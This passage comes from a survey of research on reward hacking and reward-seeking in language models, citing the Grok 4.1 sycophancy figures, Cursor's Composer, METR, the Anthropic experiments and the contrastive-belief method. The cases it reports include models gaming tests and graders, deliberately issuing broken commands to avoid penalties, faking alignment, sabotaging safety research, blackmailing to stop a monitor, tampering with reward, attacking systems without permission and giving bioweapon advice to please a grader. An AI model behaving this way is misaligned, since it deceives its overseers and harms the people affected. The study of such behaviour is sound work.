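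*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its grader favoured long answers. Before training the policy, the developers tried to remove this bias by giving the grader more varied examples, including some designed to expose its weaknesses, and by changing its architecture. These measures often failed to keep the bias from affecting the policy. The developers then monitored answer length during reinforcement learning and recalibrated the grader as soon as the policy began making answers longer for the sake of length. Tests on a fixed set of answers were again a poor guide to how the grader would behave in training. The developers give no figures for answer quality, so we can't tell whether the extra length only inflated the score or also made the answers worse.

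### Preference and honesty in Grok 4.1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used reasoning models as graders on a large scale for Grok 4.1. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), these graders scored style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, none of which a fixed rule can check. In blind comparisons during a two-week trial on live traffic, users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78 per cent of the time.

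xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, includes two tests that do not depend on whether users liked the answers. In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The dishonesty test, MASK, has 1,000 questions and checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when there is no pressure.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
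|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 43% | 49% | 46% |

Sycophancy roughly tripled in Grok 4.1. The changes in dishonesty were much smaller, and with 1,000 questions a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance. According to the card, training the model to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy. That could be true despite the increase if an earlier version of Grok 4.1 was even more sycophantic, but the card gives no figure for such a version.

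The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that greater empathy may have led to the sycophancy, though xAI names no cause. The results resemble the GPT-4o case in that users approved of the model more as it became less independent of their opinions. But the two versions of Grok differ in more than their graders, so the case shows only that a model can win a preference test while becoming more sycophantic. Honesty did not get worse in every respect, since xAI also reports that the version that answers directly made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model when both could search the web.

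### Isolating causes and counting failures

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update allows a rough before-and-after comparison. OpenAI restored the earlier version and got more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole had changed them. But the rollback undid every part of the update at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The remedy for the goblins has the same weakness, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. A proper control would be a second model trained identically except for the suspect reward, which is expensive at this scale. Neither OpenAI account describes one.

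Smaller projects can do more to check what went wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose accuracy on questions kept out of training fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent while the reward for its working behaviour was about 0.50. To test whether a limit on answer length was responsible, the developers doubled the limit, but the collapse returned. They concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause. The project did not run a full control, but it tested one rival explanation and compared the reward with a separate measure of accuracy.

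A company that investigates itself also decides what to measure and what to publish. Outside review helps somewhat. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's inquiry into a different training error, in which it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had raised. Such a reviewer can find gaps in the argument but still depends largely on the company's data. Reports like these also can't replace the controlled tests needed to establish whether a model has learned the intended trait or learned to score well with its grader.

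The published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often learned graders cause trouble. People noticed when "goblin" became common because it is a rare word, but they could easily miss a modest increase in hedging or agreement. Developers may also fix many problems without writing about them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes each attempt to game its rewards as in effect a bug report. Its model, Composer, learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded those examples and so never penalised them. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. The flaw was in the company's data handling rather than in a learned classifier, but a classifier's flaw could be just as easy to fix quietly. Developers also don't publish incident reports about graders that work well, so the number of failures and the number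 of training runs to compare them with are both unknown.

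## Experiments on whether models learn the trait or learn to please the grader

A chatbot can earn high politeness scores because training has made it polite, or because it has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards. While the grader rewards politeness, both kinds of chatbot write the same replies. They behave differently only when the grader changes or disappears, so to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the grader or the model's information about it.

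*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin, and its training scores did not reveal this. It learned a habit that worked without having any information about how the game scored it.

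Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking for a more general tendency. A reward-seeking model has some internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what that representation predicts the grader will reward. The table shows how three versions of the refund chatbot might behave.

| What the chatbot learned | Grader rewards politeness | Chatbot believes the grader now rewards curtness | No sign of a grader |
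|---|---|---|---|
| To be polite | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| To apologise | Apologises | Apologises | Apologises |
| To please the grader | Polite | Curt | Hard to predict |

Developers can usually correct a bad habit with more varied training. If they move the coin around, running right no longer earns the reward. More varied training may not correct a reward-seeker, because it can score well on the new examples too. It may only learn more about what the grader rewards.

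Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, the field's usual term for gaming a score. A reward-seeker may never game the score if good work is the easiest way to get a high one, and a model can game a test with one narrow trick without representing anything about the grader.

Some models seem to distinguish the score from the goal. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models cheated on its tests even though they showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In one set of METR's trials, which Rogero (2026) reproduces in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a model cheated 80 per cent of the time, and asking it not to cheat made no difference. This looks more like knowingly gaming a measure than like surrogation, which means mistaking the measure for the goal.

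### Exploiting flaws outside the training data

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, then tested it on biases it had not practised exploiting. Højmark and colleagues report that the model was given beliefs about what reward models prefer and generalised to behave accordingly. A collection of separate habits would not explain this. The experiment shows that a model can learn to serve a grader's preferences in general, but it does not show that ordinary training leads to this, because the researchers deliberately supplied both the beliefs and the practice.

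A model may also learn how to find flaws without being inclined to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When researchers asked the models to look for exploits of 13 new types, both found about 35 per cent. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited flaws in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

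*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless gaming later gamed scores in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers add that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed.

### Wider misconduct after cheating on coding tasks

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported an experiment in which they used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with automatic tests that the models could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

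The most reliable remedy tested was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculated models still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests that a correct program would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to pass anyway. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on a version with the loopholes closed.

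They then measured misconduct outside the programming problems. An automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model scored the conversations on eight scales. Two further scenarios gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague to expand its own role. The average of these ten scores rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

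Inoculation prompting worked here too, and the cheating models behaved about as well as those that had never cheated. The models were still rewarded for cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the misconduct. What the model had learned from its instructions about whether cheating was acceptable also seems to have mattered. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

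Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged in a debate, and approved more of its own cheating answers. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents or an inoculation prompt.

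The documents had changed what the model said about cheating, but not what it learned from cheating. Jose and Stastny think that the model already associated cheating with misconduct, and that such documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat did adopt those stances.

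### Misconduct that depended on a grader

A later Anthropic experiment produced a different pattern. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 training environments from Anthropic's production work that they knew could be gamed. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which the developer had made little effort to prevent cheating.

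In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model attacked systems it had no permission to access in order to steal the answers. The checkpoint that training started from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

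The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example unrelated to coding. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by saying that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

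This is close to the bottom row of the chatbot table, except that the model defaulted to good behaviour when there was no grader. A developer could therefore easily miss the problem, which Qi and colleagues said was very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests.

They tentatively suggested that reward hacking in training contributed to real incidents in 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic assessed its own incidents and could not identify a single root cause, and nothing in its pre-release audits had suggested misconduct this severe. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but it used environments chosen for their flaws, and an ordinary training run would contain a smaller share of flawed environments.

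### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

The simplest way to test for reward-seeking would be to tell a model what its grader rewards and see whether it complies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study by Højmark and colleagues, describes a case where a user asked for a random odd number, stray text showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

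Capable models may recognise this kind of arrangement as a test, however, and choose the answer they think the testers want. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore put the information into training documents instead of the prompt. Their method has three steps:

- A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what an OpenAI grader rewards. A matching set describes another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as wanting the opposite.
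- One copy of the model under study trains on these documents. Another trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
- Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

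The documents need to describe a party whose preferences oppose the grader's. In preliminary experiments, they described only one party's preferences, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared them. A model that wrote code in the grader's preferred style might then have been trying to please the user rather than the grader.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to complete the work. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

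| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sided strongly with the grader, whichever behaviour the grader rewarded, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have had a negative gap. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

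Honesty and task completion might differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, though the growth was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. Gaps between parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become better at absorbing the documents.

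To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader.

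On one style choice, two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat showed larger average grader gaps than the original models. The gap rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Learning to cheat therefore seems to increase reward-seeking, but by very different amounts in the two models.

The lack of safety training limits what the o3 results imply about released models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the study expected that safety training would make the model put the leadership's wishes first, and noted that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing to believe in. The honesty test addresses part of this objection, because a developer might really want honesty. It remains unclear whether safety training would remove the grader gap or only teach the model that graders reward honesty.

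### Why the findings differ on how far gaming spreads

In the coding experiments, models misbehaved in situations with no coding test to pass, whereas Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved mainly when a grader was present. Misconduct had already spread beyond the training task in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

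The difference may come from how the model represents the cheating. Astral Codex Ten points out that insecure code did not have this effect when the user wanted it for a cybersecurity class. Qi and colleagues' model may similarly have treated cheating as part of passing a test, which would limit what it learned about behaving elsewhere. The success of inoculation prompting supports this explanation, but Golechha and colleagues found no benefit, which counts against it.

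The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist proposes another explanation, which Astral Codex Ten also summarises. In this account, reflexes such as a clickbait style of writing carry over from training to ordinary use, while plans with many steps appear only where they serve the goal. ChatGPT's goblins look like a reflex, since they spread to conversations where the Nerdy reward had never applied. An attack on another computer system is a plan that would be pointless in most conversations. Jose and Stastny's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because some of their models were willing to frame a colleague when no programming test was at stake.

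Earlier training could also matter. Human feedback made MacDiarmid and colleagues' models behave well in casual chats but left misconduct in complex tasks, so a model can look well behaved in one setting because its training covered that setting. The experiments also used different models and different tests of misconduct.

It is hard to establish that a grader is absent, because a model that treats an artificial scenario as a test may act as if it is being graded even when the researchers have mentioned no grader. Some of the misconduct that looks broad could therefore be reward-seeking, as could some of the good behaviour. To compare the explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on the same tasks, then vary both how the cheating is framed and whether the model believes anyone is grading.

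### Rates of score exploitation in current models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison of current models on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates below, which show how often models in 25 scenarios exploited loopholes to score well without really completing the task.

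| Model | Developer | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The differences are large, but they depend on the choice of scenarios. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on different tasks and found reward hacking rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent. Rogero notes that some models that didn't cheat on Thaman's standard tasks did on harder versions.

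A low rate also doesn't show that a model has the intended trait. A reward-seeker that recognised a test for cheating would have a reason not to cheat. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Its 0.8 per cent rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than the same rate from a model unaware of being tested, though OpenAI's finding doesn't show that it recognised those scenarios.

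### From automatic tests to learned classifiers

Several of these studies trained models against flawed automatic tests rather than learned classifiers of good behaviour. MacDiarmid's team used programs that checked code, as did Jose and Stastny, and Højmark and colleagues studied training in which automatic grading was also central. Applying their findings to a classifier of honesty or politeness is therefore an inference.

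In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat exploiting a judge's blind spots and tampering with a test as forms of the same problem, in which training pushes a model towards whatever an imperfect evaluator fails to penalise. They suggest that a model can learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. Marks and colleagues' results with reward-model biases are consistent with this hypothesis.

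Coding models and chatbots may also learn different things from their graders. A coding model can often run a test, read the error and try again, which gives it detailed information about the grader while it works. A chatbot trained on a politeness classifier usually gets no feedback until its reply is finished, and then only through changes to its parameters. It may therefore be more likely to learn a habit such as apologising than a general policy of pleasing the classifier. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders with looser rubrics, which it can only influence through flattery and similar means. He expects models to treat people more like the second kind of grader, so their misconduct towards users would be subtler.

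The lie-detector experiment is closer to the case of a learned classifier, because a detector influenced the labels and many of the policies learned to evade it. But Cundy and Gleave did not then change the policies' beliefs about the detector, so their results can't show whether the honest policies had learned honesty or that lies get caught. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this by training one copy of an honest policy on documents in which the grader rewards convincing lies and another on documents in which it rewards the truth.
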